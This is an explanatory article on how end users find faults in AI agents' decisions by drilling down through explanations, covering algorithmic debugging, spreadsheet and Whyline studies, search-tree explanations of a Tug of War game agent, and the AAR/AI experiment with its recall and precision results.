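# How end users find faults in an AI agent's decisions by drilling down through its explanations

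## Faults, explanations and the logic of drilling down

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as moves in a game, a robot's route through a kitchen or clicks on a web page. Many agents come with explanations, such as a diagram of the options compared, a step-by-step plan or a written record of actions and reasons. When an agent behaves badly, a person can work through its explanation to find where the reasoning went wrong. Programmers have long done something similar with code. Researchers have also given this task to people who did not build the agent and may know nothing about AI, partly because these people see the bad decisions first and are often the only ones who can tell that a decision was bad.

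Suppose a traveller in London asks a travel agent program for a trip to Athens, where she has a meeting at 14:00. The program books a flight that lands at 15:10. The late arrival is a *failure*, which is a decision or result that the user can see and judges not good enough. A *fault*, or bug, is the erroneous reasoning or component that may cause a failure. Here, one step in the program failed to convert the landing time from London time (13:10) to Athens time, which is two hours ahead, before comparing it with the meeting time. The program therefore calculated that she would arrive fifty minutes early.

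A fault does not always cause a failure. A defect in code can cause a failure only if some input makes the program execute it (Zeller, 2003). On a trip to Edinburgh, for example, the program has no times to convert, so a defect in its conversion code would have no effect. Users may also see a failure where there is no fault. A traveller who has forgotten that she asked for the cheapest fare may blame the program for a flight that follows her instructions.

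Studies of ordinary software define faults more strictly. *Strategies and Behaviors of End-User Programmers with Interactive Fault Localization* (Prabhakararao, Cook and colleagues, 2003) defines a failure as an incorrect output value given the inputs, and a fault as the incorrect formula that produced it. The study used spreadsheets, where a payroll total is right or wrong regardless of opinion. A trip has no such total, so the looser definition is needed here.

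*Fault localisation* means finding where the fault lies in the agent's reasoning, as the explanation shows it, and does not include repair. An *end user* is someone who uses or judges the agent but did not build it and need not know AI. A *domain-knowledgeable user* is an end user who knows the task well, such as a secretary who has booked flights for twenty years. The user searches either the *decision structure*, the parts from which the program built its decision, or a *trace*, the record of steps, stated reasons and results that the agent displays. *Drill-down* is moving from a summary to the details beneath it. A *problem report* is anything the user marks and describes as wrong, whether or not there is a real fault, and a *label* is a short name she gives to a suspected fault.

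Two figures measure how well she did. *Recall* is the share of the known faults that she found, and *precision* is the share of her reports that point to real faults. Suppose the program has five known faults and she files eight reports. Four reports point to real faults, but two of them describe the same fault. She has found three of the five faults, so her recall is 60%, and four of her eight reports are correct, so her precision is 50%. Calculating recall requires a list of known faults, so experimenters plant faults in an agent or settle the list beforehand, as in one experiment where game players searched for ten known faults.

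The explanation itself can be unsound or incomplete. *Soundness* is how truthfully it describes what the agent computed, and *completeness* is how much of that computation it covers. If the agent picked the flight for its commission but the explanation gives price as the reason, the traveller may report a fault in a price comparison that never took place. If the explanation has no entry for the time conversion, she will not reach the fault by drilling down.

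### Searching from the top

The logic of drilling down comes from algorithmic debugging, a technique for finding errors in code that Ehud Shapiro proposed in 1982. A tool first records a failed run of the program as a tree, with the final result at the root and, under each result, the smaller results that went into it. A person then marks results as expected or not. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes the target of the search as a computation that "produced an erroneous result from correct subcomputations". A wrong result alone does not prove that a computation is at fault, because it may have worked properly on wrong results from the computations below it.

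Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* reduces the procedure to a loop. A programmer lists the origins of the wrong result and checks each one. If an origin is wrong, the programmer repeats the process from there. If all are right, the error arose where the program combined them.

In the Athens case, the trip might rest on the program's reading of the request, the flight, the hotel and the airport transfer. The traveller finds the request right and the flight wrong, so she opens the flight. The list of candidate flights looks fine, but the timing check passed a flight it should have rejected. Inside the timing check, the departure time and duration are right, but the arrival time given for Athens, 13:10, is wrong. The arrival time has no further parts to check, so she has located the fault. This took seven judgements, and she did not need to look at the hotel.

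Shapiro's own two search orders differ from top-down search. One worked upwards from the smallest results, and the other, divide and query, picked at each step a result that split the remaining tree roughly in half. Silva (2011), in *A Survey on Algorithmic Debugging Strategies*, credits top-down search to Av-Ron in 1984, while Caballero and colleagues, in their later survey, credit it to Lloyd in 1987. Silva runs all three on the same faulty program, whose tree has 27 results. Working upwards takes 19 questions, top-down search takes 12, and divide and query takes six. But divide and query is harder for people to follow, because consecutive questions can concern unrelated parts of the computation and the person needs time to reorient after each jump. Top-down search keeps to one line of thought, which makes it the natural model for someone reading an explanation.

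Drilling down saves more judgements in larger trees. A tree with three levels below the root and four branches at each split has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 parts below the root. A top-down searcher judges at most four parts on each level before she descends or stops, so she needs at most 12 judgements, a seventh of the total.

Those 12 judgements all have to be right, however. If she judges each part correctly 90% of the time, and each judgement is independent of the others, the probability of a clean run is

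0.9¹² ≈ 0.28.

A person who is right nine times in ten will therefore go wrong in more than two out of three worst-case searches, which take twelve steps. If she descends as soon as she meets a wrong part, and the fault is equally likely to be in any of the 64 lowest parts, she needs 7.5 judgements on average and finishes without error about 46% of the time. To succeed in 95% of the twelve-step searches, she would have to make each judgement correctly 99.6% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent, but someone who overlooks time zones once will probably overlook them again, so real errors cluster in particular people and kinds of fault.

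The procedure also gives no sign when the traveller misjudges a step, and it still ends with a definite but false answer. If she wrongly accepts the flight, she goes on to the hotel and the transfer, finds them in order, and concludes that the program must have combined four good parts badly. If she wrongly rejects the hotel, she opens it, finds every detail correct, and concludes that the hotel step itself is at fault.

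### What the search takes for granted

Top-down search works only if the fault shows at every level above it. Silva gives a case in which two wrong results combine by chance into a right one. Although a wrong result always means there is a fault somewhere in or under it, faults can also lie beneath a right result, and a searcher who accepts that result discards the whole branch. This can easily happen with an agent that adds up dozens of scores to rank its options, since one bad score will often leave the ranking unchanged. Silva also notes that the search can end at a part that is faulty but did not contribute to the failure that prompted the search.

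The method also assumes that a person can judge each part on its own. Caballero and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up everyone older than 42 in a database. Nobody can say whether the answer is right without seeing the database. Similarly, the list of candidate flights looked fine to the traveller, but she could not tell whether the best one was missing. A part can also be hard to judge because of its size. Both surveys mention a debugger for the programming language Mercury that once produced a single question of more than 1,400 lines.

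When one part of a program passes its result to another at the same level, the user may blame the wrong part. Suppose the program booked a hotel for a traveller it wrongly expected to land at 13:10. The hotel may be a sensible choice for that time but useless for the actual arrival time. If the user marks the booking wrong, the search goes into the hotel step, which contains no fault. Debugging research has a third answer for this case besides yes and no, "inadmissible", which Silva traces to Pereira in 1986. It means that the part should never have received such an input, so the search turns to wherever the input came from. Some tools also accept "I don't know".

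Above all, the person must know what a correct result looks like. This is trivial for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and Silva remarks that the programmer need not even see the code. It is often harder when the only standard is what the user would accept. She may not have decided whether a shorter flight is worth another eighty pounds until she has to book, and she may need to see the rejected flights before she can say whether the chosen one was good. Drilling down also takes her to details she is less able to judge. She has firm views about the trip as a whole, but none about a "comfort score" of 0.62 for one leg of it, because she never had any reason to expect that or any other number.

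Zeller observes that these troubles would disappear if an automatic check against a written specification replaced the person, but no one can write such a specification for matters of taste or trade-offs. He also complains about the early tools: "Programmers prefer driving to being driven." Caballero and colleagues agree that users resented the fixed order of questions, and suggest letting them explore the tree freely. Most explanations of AI agents allow this. However, the search is guaranteed to end at a faulty part only if the person checks every necessary branch, and a user who explores freely may skip one.

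### Spreadsheets and the Whyline

Spreadsheet users were the first people without a programmer's training to try fault localisation. *Interactive, Visual Fault Localization Support for End-User Programmers* (Ruthruff, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) describes the tool they used, which was built by a group at Oregon State University. Users ticked cells with correct values and put an X in cells with wrong ones. The program then shaded every formula cell that had contributed to a wrong value, using darker shading where the fault was more likely to be. In the version that Prabhakararao and colleagues tested, a cell's basic score was twice the number of X-marks that reached it through the chain of formulas, minus the number of ticks that reached it, with a minimum of one. A cell reached by three X-marks and one tick scored five, which counted as high.

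They watched ten business students with spreadsheet experience think aloud while debugging two spreadsheets, one for course grades and a larger one for a payroll, each with five planted faults. Half the students had the shading. All of them received a written description of what each spreadsheet should do, with one or two examples of correct output. Some students opened formulas in no particular order, while others followed a wrong value back through the cells that fed it, which is top-down search. The choice of method made little difference when the wrong value and the wrong formula were in the same cell. But when the fault was further back, students found it only by following the chain. They found 16 such faults, and in seven of those cases the student had first looked around at random, got nowhere, and switched.

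Four of the five students who had the shading used it at least once, mostly as a last resort when they were stuck. Once the colours appeared, they searched only the shaded cells, and they started with the darkest in 77% of these searches. One student placed his first X-mark in a cell that used only raw inputs, learned nothing from the result, and never placed another.

Their mistakes affect the arithmetic of the 84 parts. The five students placed 241 ticks, and 11 of them, under 5%, approved a wrong value. None of their X-marks was wrong. Students ticked cells when they were unsure, in one case because a value seemed "right for now", but they placed X-marks only when they felt certain. Wrong approvals are the more damaging error in a top-down search, because accepting a bad part hides the fault. Four of the wrong ticks distorted the shading and delayed three students. One searched for more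 than six minutes, and another did nothing for nearly seven. Five people are too few to establish an error rate, but at 95% accuracy per tick, twelve independent judgements would all be right only about 54% of the time, and these students had the advantage of a specification to check against. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers*, Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel (2005) treated such mistakes as something to design for, arguing that many techniques made for professionals cannot cope with unreliable answers.

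The Whyline, built at Carnegie Mellon University, was designed around the questions people ask when a program surprises them. In *Designing the Whyline*, Ko and Myers report that in their earlier studies these questions took the form "why did" or "why didn't", and that 68% were "why didn't" questions. They added the tool to a teaching environment for making 3D animations, where programmers could choose either kind of question from menus. In their example, a programmer writing a Pac-Man game asks why Pac did not shrink when the ghost touched him. The answer is a short timeline of the events that prevented it, and she can double-click any event to see what caused it. She learns that Pac had already eaten the big dot, so the ghost was no longer chasing him. Her code was correct, and the problem she noticed came from her own mistaken expectation.

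To test the tool, Ko and Myers gave master's students in human-computer interaction, whose programming experience ranged from beginner to extensive, 90 minutes to build the game. Five students used the Whyline, and they were compared with four students from an earlier study who worked without it. In six debugging situations that arose in both groups, students with the tool reached a diagnosis almost eight times faster on average. In one of these, diagnosis took 38 seconds with the tool and 330 without it. Students with the tool also completed an average of 3.2 of the game's six tasks, compared with 2.25 for the other group. The size of the gain is uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers kept improving the prototype between sessions. The first participant used a version without "why didn't" questions and called it useless.

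The Whyline's users were programmers working on their own code, while the business students were closer to end users in the sense used here, but both groups searched programs that people had written. Drilling down led to a formula or a missing instruction, and someone could compare the code with its purpose and correct it. Much of a learned agent's behaviour can't be traced to anything a person wrote. If training produces an estimate that one move in a game is worth 0.7 and another 0.4, nobody wrote either number or a rule for what it should be. A user who drills down to these estimates can still object to them, but she has to rely on what she knows about the game.

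## Reading the search tree of a game-playing agent

An agent can use learned estimates within a structure that people can read. A group at Oregon State University built such an agent for Tug of War, a game the group made with the engine of the strategy game StarCraft II. Two AI players compete on a map with two separate lanes, top and bottom, and each player has a base at its end of each lane. A game lasts up to 40 rounds of 30 seconds. Before each round, each player buys buildings in a single lane, and neither sees the other's purchase until both have decided. Every building then produces one soldier per round, which marches down the lane and fights without further orders. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases survive the last round, the player with the weakest base loses.

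Players' only decisions in the game are what to buy, but they have many options. A marine building costs 50 minerals (the game's money), a baneling building 75 and an immortal building 200. These prices come from *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), which describes a fixed sequence of questions for assessing an agent decision by decision. A player with 200 minerals can choose among 21 purchases, including buying nothing, and a player with 1,000 minerals can choose among 715. Players can also buy up to three pylons, which raise their income.

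### How the agent chooses

The agent relies on three functions, all of them neural networks that learned from practice games. The action ranker gives a quick score to any purchase in any state of the game. The transition function takes a state and both players' purchases and predicts the state one round later. The leaf evaluator estimates how the game will end from a given state. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, describe how the agent combines them at each decision:

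1. It ranks every action it can afford and keeps the best 20.
2. It ranks the opponent's actions from the opponent's side and keeps the best 10.
3. For each of the 200 pairs, it predicts the state of the game one round later.
4. From each of those states it repeats the process with fewer actions, five of its own and three replies, which gives 3,000 predicted states two rounds ahead.
5. It estimates the outcome from each of these 3,000 states and passes the values back to the start by minimax.

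Minimax is a rule for choosing a move on the assumption that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. The agent values each action by the outcome after that reply and picks the action with the highest value.

Suppose that the agent looks one round ahead and compares two actions. The opponent has two possible replies to each. The replies to action A leave the agent with a 0.7 or 0.6 chance of winning, and the replies to action B leave it with 0.8 or 0.3. The agent values each action by its worst reply, so A is worth 0.6, B is worth 0.3, and the agent picks A. If the evaluator misjudges the 0.3 as 0.9, B appears to be worth 0.8, so the agent picks B and has only a 0.3 chance of winning against an opponent who replies well. If the evaluator instead misjudges the 0.8 as 0.5, B is still worth 0.3 and the agent still picks A, so the fault causes no failure. No error in that one number could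 change the choice, because B's other reply limits its value to 0.3.

A top-down search would also miss the misjudged 0.8, because it lies beneath a correct value, B's 0.3. A smaller error in the other number, such as misjudging 0.3 as 0.5, would raise B's value without changing the agent's choice. A user could notice that error only if she examined an action the agent had rejected.

The user may also be checking a better player than herself. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) judged that after two days of training their agent was probably stronger than most people with some experience of the game. Such a user can seldom say with confidence that a purchase was bad, but she may still recognise an impossible prediction in the tree. Lam and colleagues built their approach on this, reasoning that if the learned functions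 were perfect, the agent would play perfectly, so any bad move must come from a wrong prediction. The user can then check predictions one at a time, without following how thousands of them combine.

That argument is slightly too strong. The two players buy at the same moment, but minimax treats the opponent as if it could see the agent's purchase before replying. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors is to be unpredictable, and minimax always picks the same purchase in the same state. Some weak moves may therefore come from the search method itself, and a user who checked the tree behind one of them would find no wrong predictions.

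### The tree on the screen

Lam and colleagues gave users two screens. The first replays the game, with a timeline for jumping to any decision and a chart of the estimated chance of winning for each of the 20 actions, sorted from best to worst. A button opens the second screen, which shows the search tree for that decision from left to right. The current state is on the far left, drawn as a small map with the number of soldiers of each type in each part of each lane. Each base has a health bar, with remaining health in green and damage in red. The boxes to the right of the current state show the two players' purchases, then the predicted state, then another pair of purchases and the state after that.

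At first the screen shows only the path that minimax selected. From any point on it, the user can open the next-best action or follow a branch to its end, and can hide branches again or rearrange them to compare two futures. In one tree, for round 20, the agent's first choice was to add a marine building and an immortal building in the top lane, predicting that the opponent would add five marine buildings there. The screen showed an 88.8% chance that this path would win by destroying the opponent's top base. Further down, the user could open the fourth-best action and see a chance of 84.0%.

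The outcome bars give more detail than a single chance of winning. For each of the four bases, the leaf evaluator estimates the probability that the base will be destroyed and the probability that it will be the weakest after the last round. Every game ends in one of these eight ways, so the probabilities add up to 100%, and the agent's chance of winning is the sum of the four for the opponent's bases. In Khanna and colleagues' version, each base has its own bar, with red for destruction and pink for finishing weakest. A user can see, for example, that a high chance of winning depends almost entirely on the top lane, and then check whether the agent has enough soldiers there.

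Many learned agents have no search tree like this to drill into. They compute a value for each action and choose the one with the highest. To imitate such an agent, Dodge and colleagues hid everything below the first row of actions and called what remained a "search stump". A reader can widen the stump by revealing more actions, but can't deepen it.

In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues redesigned the screens for people who know the game but not AI. They thought that showing the whole tree at once would overwhelm these users, so their version starts with charts of the entire game, leads from there to one decision, and only then opens the tree. Each action first appears as a single sentence, such as one giving a 99.3% chance of winning if the agent buys four marines, and the user can expand it to see the predicted states. Even the full tree doesn't show how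 the networks arrived at a prediction, because the designers thought non-experts were unlikely to be interested.

The example used to illustrate the design follows an invented user called Jane, so it is not evidence of what real users can do, but it is based on behaviour found in the trained agent. Jane opens two purchases that differ by one marine, the least powerful unit in the game. The agent's estimated chance of winning is 98.7% with the extra marine and 0.5% without it. Jane doesn't know the right figure for either purchase, but she can tell that the two should not be so far apart.

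### Five experts and thirteen lost games

In their 2021 case study, Lam and colleagues tested whether anyone could find faults in trees of this size. The searchers were three of the software's main developers and two of the agent's main designers, so none of them was an end user. They worked together for about four hours over several sessions. Lam and colleagues chose experts because they thought experts would probably be the first to benefit from such a tool, and they wanted to see whether experts could use it before trying it on anyone else.

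The team began by collecting 13 games that the agent had lost, since a loss suggested a fault in its reasoning. They soon stopped examining the opening rounds, where almost every action had the same estimated chance of winning, perhaps because a strong player can recover from an early mistake. They then focused on decisions just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning and decisions where the estimates differed sharply between actions. They used these signs to find places to open a tree, but they chose among them by intuition and had no automatic way to rank them.

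In one of these trees, the agent predicted that its bottom base would be close to destruction in round 39 but have more health in round 40, although nothing in the game can repair a base. In another, both players bought only in the top lane, yet the predicted number of marines in the bottom lane changed with what they bought. In a third, the agent predicted that the opponent would have two immortals without a building that could produce them. All three faults were in the transition function. The team suspected that it had been trained on too few examples of such situations. For instance, the agent usually won its later training games, so its own bases were rarely close to destruction.

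The team also found faults in how the agent valued states. On one path the agent's base had roughly zero health, which should have ended the game, but the search continued for another round and gave the agent some chance of winning from a position that could not exist. This ranked a path that ended in defeat above a better one. Lam and colleagues concede that the fault may lie in the procedure that built the tree, which should have stopped there, rather than in the evaluator. In another case, two almost identical sequences of purchases led to almost identical states, but the evaluator predicted a win in the top lane for one and in the bottom lane for the other.

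A beginner who had read the rules could confirm that a base cannot heal. The two similar states are a less clear case, because a small difference can sometimes decide a close battle, and only someone with experience of the game could judge whether this one should. Neither judgement requires knowledge of neural networks, which is some reason to expect that players could make them too. Khanna and colleagues later tested this with players who had no AI training.

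Lam and colleagues stress that the faults did not necessarily show in the action the agent chose. A person who watched only the replay could have missed them, just as she would miss the misjudged 0.8. Finding them is still useful, because an error that makes no difference in one game may decide another. But a fault in the tree of a lost game may not have caused the loss. Lam and colleagues report no attempt to correct the wrong predictions and see whether the agent would then have chosen differently. The case study also had no list of known faults, so there is no way to calculate the team's recall.

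### From one fault to a query

Most of the faults had short, general descriptions. The team wrote a script that searched every tree from six lost games for one of these faults, a predicted increase in a base's health. In four of the six games, the agent had made this error shortly before it lost. In some cases the predicted increase was more than 10%, enough to mislead the agent in a close game.

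*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) developed the script into a general tool. It stores every predicted state and action in a database, and the user writes a rule for something that should never happen, such as a base gaining health over a round. The tool counts the violations at each decision and highlights them in the tree. The agent's developers tried it on one game the agent lost, which contained 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions from one state to the next. The opponent's top base gained health in 26,540 of those transitions, about a quarter, and the agent's own top base gained health in 2,403.

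Developers can also use counts to guess where a fault comes from. The developers found 663 states with immortals that no building could have produced, 611 of them in the tree for the agent's last decision. When they ran the same query for banelings, they found two such states. Banelings are cheaper and the agent buys them more often, so the developers suspected the agent had too little experience with immortals.

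Some rules can expose faults even when nobody knows the right answer. The top and bottom lanes work the same way, so if the tool swaps everything in one lane with everything in the other, the estimated chances of winning should swap too. If a state gets 0.7 and its mirror image gets 0.4, a user can spot the fault without knowing whether 0.7 is correct.

Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train such agents, then tried the tool. None had seen the game or the agent before. After a 30-minute tutorial, they wrote 126 rules in the rest of the two-hour session. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game and that 12 described things that were usually true and worth investigating. The other 16, about 13%, rested on a mistaken belief about the game. One student wrote that the agent should have no chance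 of winning in the top lane if its base there had zero health, and found that the agent's predictions broke this rule too.

A mistaken rule is worse than a mistaken judgement about one state because it can produce thousands of false reports at once. Even correct rules can flag errors that hardly matter. In one example, the tool highlighted a base whose predicted health rose from 1,991 to 1,994 out of 2,000, an impossible increase but one unlikely to affect a purchase. The count shows how common an error is, but the user has to open the tree to see whether it could have changed a decision.

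### What the tree leaves out

A full tree contains 3,200 predicted states for a single decision. At ten seconds each, a user would need almost nine hours to check them all. Minimax lets her skip most of them. In the small example, she can confirm that A beats B by checking both of A's values and only one of B's, the 0.3, because one damaging reply is enough to rule out an action. Similarly, she can confirm the agent's choice among the actions it kept by checking about 150 of the 3,200 states, and a fault anywhere else in the tree cannot make that choice wrong. However, she would have to find those states and judge their estimates, which is much harder than spotting a base that heals. Lam and colleagues compare an unguided search to looking for a needle in a haystack and suggest that people may need a set procedure.

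The tree also shows the game in less detail than the replay does. The agent's version of a state divides each lane into four areas and counts the soldiers of each type in each area, but does not record their health, so five unhurt marines look the same as five nearly dead ones. If the agent sends reinforcements to the wrong lane for this reason, the user may see the wounded marines in the replay but find nothing wrong in the tree, because the agent's reasoning started without that information.

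Pruning causes a different problem, because the agent's mistake may lie in a branch that the tree doesn't show. Suppose a third action, C, would have left the agent with a 0.9 chance of winning whatever the opponent did, but the action ranker placed it 21st, so the agent pruned it. The agent picks A, and every number shown is correct, but C does not appear in the tree. Discarding one of the opponent's replies can do as much harm. If the ranker drops the reply that leaves B with 0.3, B appears to be worth 0.8 and the agent picks it. Khanna and colleagues point out that even the researchers could not see some of these branches, because the agent had pruned them to save computing time. A user can notice a missing move only if they know the game well enough to think of it.

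The replay sometimes gives a clue to a fault. In Jane's example, the agent predicted that the opponent would buy one immortal, but the opponent bought nine marines. Minimax looks for the most damaging reply, not the most likely one, so a mismatch like this does not prove a fault. It becomes suspicious if the real purchase hurt the agent more than the predicted one would have.

All of these methods require the agent to plan in terms people can understand, such as marines, lanes and base health. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, also searches a tree, but each state is a string of numbers whose meaning emerged in training. A user could open every branch and find nothing to compare with the rules of the game. In 2022, Lam and colleagues knew of no reliable way to translate such states into terms a person could query.

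## An experiment in which game players searched for ten known faults

Lam and colleagues suggested that people may need a set procedure to search a tree of thousands of predictions. The Oregon State group already had a candidate, AAR/AI, and Khanna and colleagues tested it on 65 people who played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. All 65 saw the same explanations, which contained ten known faults. Thirty-three followed AAR/AI and 32 searched without it. Because the researchers knew the faults, they could calculate recall and precision.

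### From army training to game agents

The U.S. Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training exercises. A leader restates the aim of the exercise, and sometimes the opposing side's aim, then asks the group open questions about what happened. The group agrees on one account, discusses what went wrong and plans for the next exercise. Fire crews, hospitals and transport services have since adopted versions of the method. Dodge and colleagues cite an analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall, although the reviews in those studies covered the performance of people, not machines.

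Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted the review for one person judging an AI agent. A soldier can answer when the leader asks why he took a particular road. An agent of this kind cannot, so the person studies its explanation instead. The process has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the rules of the game and how the assessment will work.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
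3. Before each decision, the assessor predicts what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the decision and describes what happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, with the help of the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor says what she would change about the decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor sums up what she has learned about the agent.

The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 for every decision under review. These steps suit fault localisation because they require her to work out what a correct result would look like. In step 3 she commits to an expectation before she sees what the agent did, and in step 6 she names an alternative.

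### Two small studies without a comparison group

Mai and colleagues first tried the process with 11 students who had taken no AI classes. The students thought aloud while they reviewed every third decision in a game, using a paper diagram of the agent's four best actions. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised or logical. One disagreed, saying that long experience of such games was enough to understand the agent. Some found the questions repetitive.

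The questions changed what students talked about. When the facilitator asked what should happen next, 71 of the 122 coded statements were about possible events. When the facilitator asked what the students would change, 56 of 114 were about how to get a better result. But students still read too much into the diagram. One described the agent's purchases as "a whole game plan from the beginning", although the agent looked only two rounds ahead.

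Dodge's doctoral thesis, *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (2022), describes a second study with 22 students, all of whom used AAR/AI. Some had the full search tree and others had only the search stump. Students with the full tree wrote nine bug reports that drew on the explanation, and students with the stump wrote four. In all four, the students objected to the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it had not spent its remaining minerals. Students with the full tree also caught specific false predictions, such as a wrong number of marines. Among the 15 students who rated the workload afterwards, those with the full tree reported less mental demand and effort but more frustration than those with the stump.

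Everyone in both studies used AAR/AI, so neither study could show whether people would have done worse without it. The researchers also had no list of known faults to check the students' reports against. Khanna and colleagues designed their experiment to address both problems.

### A two-hour search

All 65 players had spent at least ten hours on real-time strategy games, so they count as users who know the domain, although few would have seen this game before. Two-thirds were students, three-quarters were men, and the median age was 24. They joined by video call, in sessions of one to seven people, and each received a $20 gift card. The researchers assigned each player to one of the two groups by coin toss.

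Each session began with a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes on the game and the explanations. A researcher told the players that the agent would lose and that their task was to find "problems" in its actions. The researcher gave some examples, such as buying in both lanes at once, which the rules forbid, but did not define "problem". The instruction was "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem."

The players then watched a sped-up replay, which paused at round 8. They predicted which lane the agent would build in and what it would buy, watched it make the purchase, and wrote down what it had done. They then opened the explanation, clicked on anything that looked wrong and described it. They had between 10 and 40 minutes for this, and then did the same at round 15. The explanation was a reduced search tree showing five of the agent's 20 actions: the two best, the middle one and the two worst.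 Each action had a row showing the predicted states for the next two rounds, followed by a forecast of the result. Players could zoom in or hide parts of the tree, but they could not open the other 15 actions.

AAR/AI added four things to this procedure:

- After watching each purchase, players in the AAR/AI group also wrote why they thought the agent had made it and what they would change.
- For each problem they reported in the tree, they answered the same three questions: what was wrong, why, and what should change. The comparison group wrote a single description.
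- Once they started on a row, they had to finish it before moving to another. They could look at it again later, but could not alter their answers. The comparison group moved between rows as they liked.
- They could give each problem a label of their own choosing. The comparison group had no box for this.

The comparison group therefore also did the first four steps of AAR/AI. Its members had the same briefing, made the same predictions and described what the agent had done. The experiment measured the effect of the remaining steps, so it may understate the difference between AAR/AI and no procedure at all.

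### The ten faults

Khanna and colleagues chose ten errors that the agent had really made, five at each of the two decisions. To find them, they wrote scripts that searched the agent's trees for predictions that broke the rules of the game, then checked the results by hand. In trial runs, people rarely found the subtler errors. The researchers worried that if almost nobody found anything, the two groups would look the same whether or not the process worked, so they exaggerated nine of the ten errors by editing values in the tree.

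| Round | What the explanation showed | Why it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A near-certain win if the agent bought one marine, but a near-certain defeat if it bought two | One extra marine could not reverse the result |
| 8 | 21 of the agent's marines in the top lane | The agent had only four marine buildings there |
| 8 | A damaged base with more health one round later | Bases cannot heal |
| 8 | Two opposing immortals | The opponent had one immortal building, which makes one per round |
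| 8 | A forecast of victory after the agent's own base had reached zero health | The agent had already lost |
| 15 | One marine fewer in the top lane on one branch than on two others | All three branches had the same purchases in that lane, and the lanes do not affect each other |
| 15 | A 76% chance of winning in the bottom lane | The agent had bought nothing there, and similar branches pointed to a win in the top lane |
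| 15 | An opposing immortal | The opponent had no immortal building |
| 15 | A forecast of defeat after the opponent's top base had fallen | The agent had already won |
| 15 | A 23% chance of victory after the agent's bottom base had fallen | The agent had already lost |

The base that heals is one of the easier faults to confirm. On one branch, the agent predicted that a base in the bottom lane would be heavily damaged, then undamaged a round later. The researchers had set its health to 20 in the first state and 100 in the next. Neither state looks odd alone, so a player has to follow the branch and compare the health bars, but the only rule she needs to know is that bases don't heal. One player reported that the bar was low in the first state and then full. A player using AAR/AI would also guess why the agent had predicted this and say that the health should have stayed at 20 or fallen.

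The forecast that flips is harder to spot because the player has to compare branches instead of following one. On the branch where the agent bought one marine, it forecast a chance above 99% of winning by destroying the opponent's top base. On the next branch it bought two marines, and its forecast fell to 0.1% because it expected to lose its own bottom base. The rules allow a forecast of 0.1%, so a player can tell that the two forecasts are incompatible only by comparing the purchases that led to them. She then needs a third branch, where the agent also predicted a win, to decide which forecast is wrong.

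The flipped forecast probably had no effect on what the agent did, because the minimax calculation would discard a false 0.1% next to a 99%. Players got credit for finding such a fault whether or not it helped explain the defeat they were investigating.

Exaggeration also made the explanation less sound, because the agent had not computed some of the numbers on the screen. For example, the agent forecast victory after its base had reached zero health, but the researchers had set the health to zero themselves. They had therefore partly created the contradiction, although Lam and colleagues had found a similar one in the unedited agent.

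### How the researchers scored reports

Each fault was worth two points, one for marking the right place in the tree and one for describing the fault correctly. A partly correct description earned half a point. Two researchers scored a fifth of the reports separately, agreed on about 81% of the codes, and then divided the rest between them. A player could earn several points with one report if it covered more than one fault, but could earn the points for each fault only once. The two measures were

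recall = points ÷ (2 × number of faults)

precision = points ÷ (2 × number of reports).

Khanna and colleagues illustrate this with three invented players, who search for three faults and can therefore earn up to six points:

| Player | Reports | Points | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| Bob | 2 | 1 | 17% | 25% |
| Cindy | 4 | 3 | 50% | 38% |

Alice locates and describes two of the faults and misses the third. Bob describes one fault correctly but marks the wrong place. Cindy marks the right place for one fault in all four of her reports and describes it correctly in two, which earns her two points for that fault. One of those reports also marks the place of another fault, which earns her a third point.

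Cindy's precision is 38% under this scoring, although all four of her reports point to a real fault, because she loses credit for repeating herself and for giving an incomplete description. Her ordinary precision would be 100%. Khanna and colleagues warn that their figures are not directly comparable with those from other research on fault localisation.

### What the players found

The players who followed AAR/AI did better on all the main measures:

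| Average per player | AAR/AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The maximum score was 20 points, two for locating and describing each of the ten faults. Players in the AAR/AI group averaged about 4.7 points, equivalent to locating and describing two faults and part of a third. Players in the comparison group averaged 1.6, less than the score for one complete fault. Some players scored far higher, and at least one using AAR/AI earned 14.

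The difference in recall was large compared with the variation between players. If the process had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such experiments. The evidence on precision is weaker, because a difference as large as that between 0.179 and 0.116 would occur by chance about once in 22 experiments.

Khanna and colleagues also report that players using AAR/AI were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio of 5.9, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of finding a fault are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it. If 40% of one group and 10% of another find a fault, the first group's odds (0.4/0.6) are six times the second's (0.1/0.9), but people in the first group are only four times as likely to find the fault. Mean recall was about three times as high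 with AAR/AI as without it, which is a better guide to how much more an average player found.

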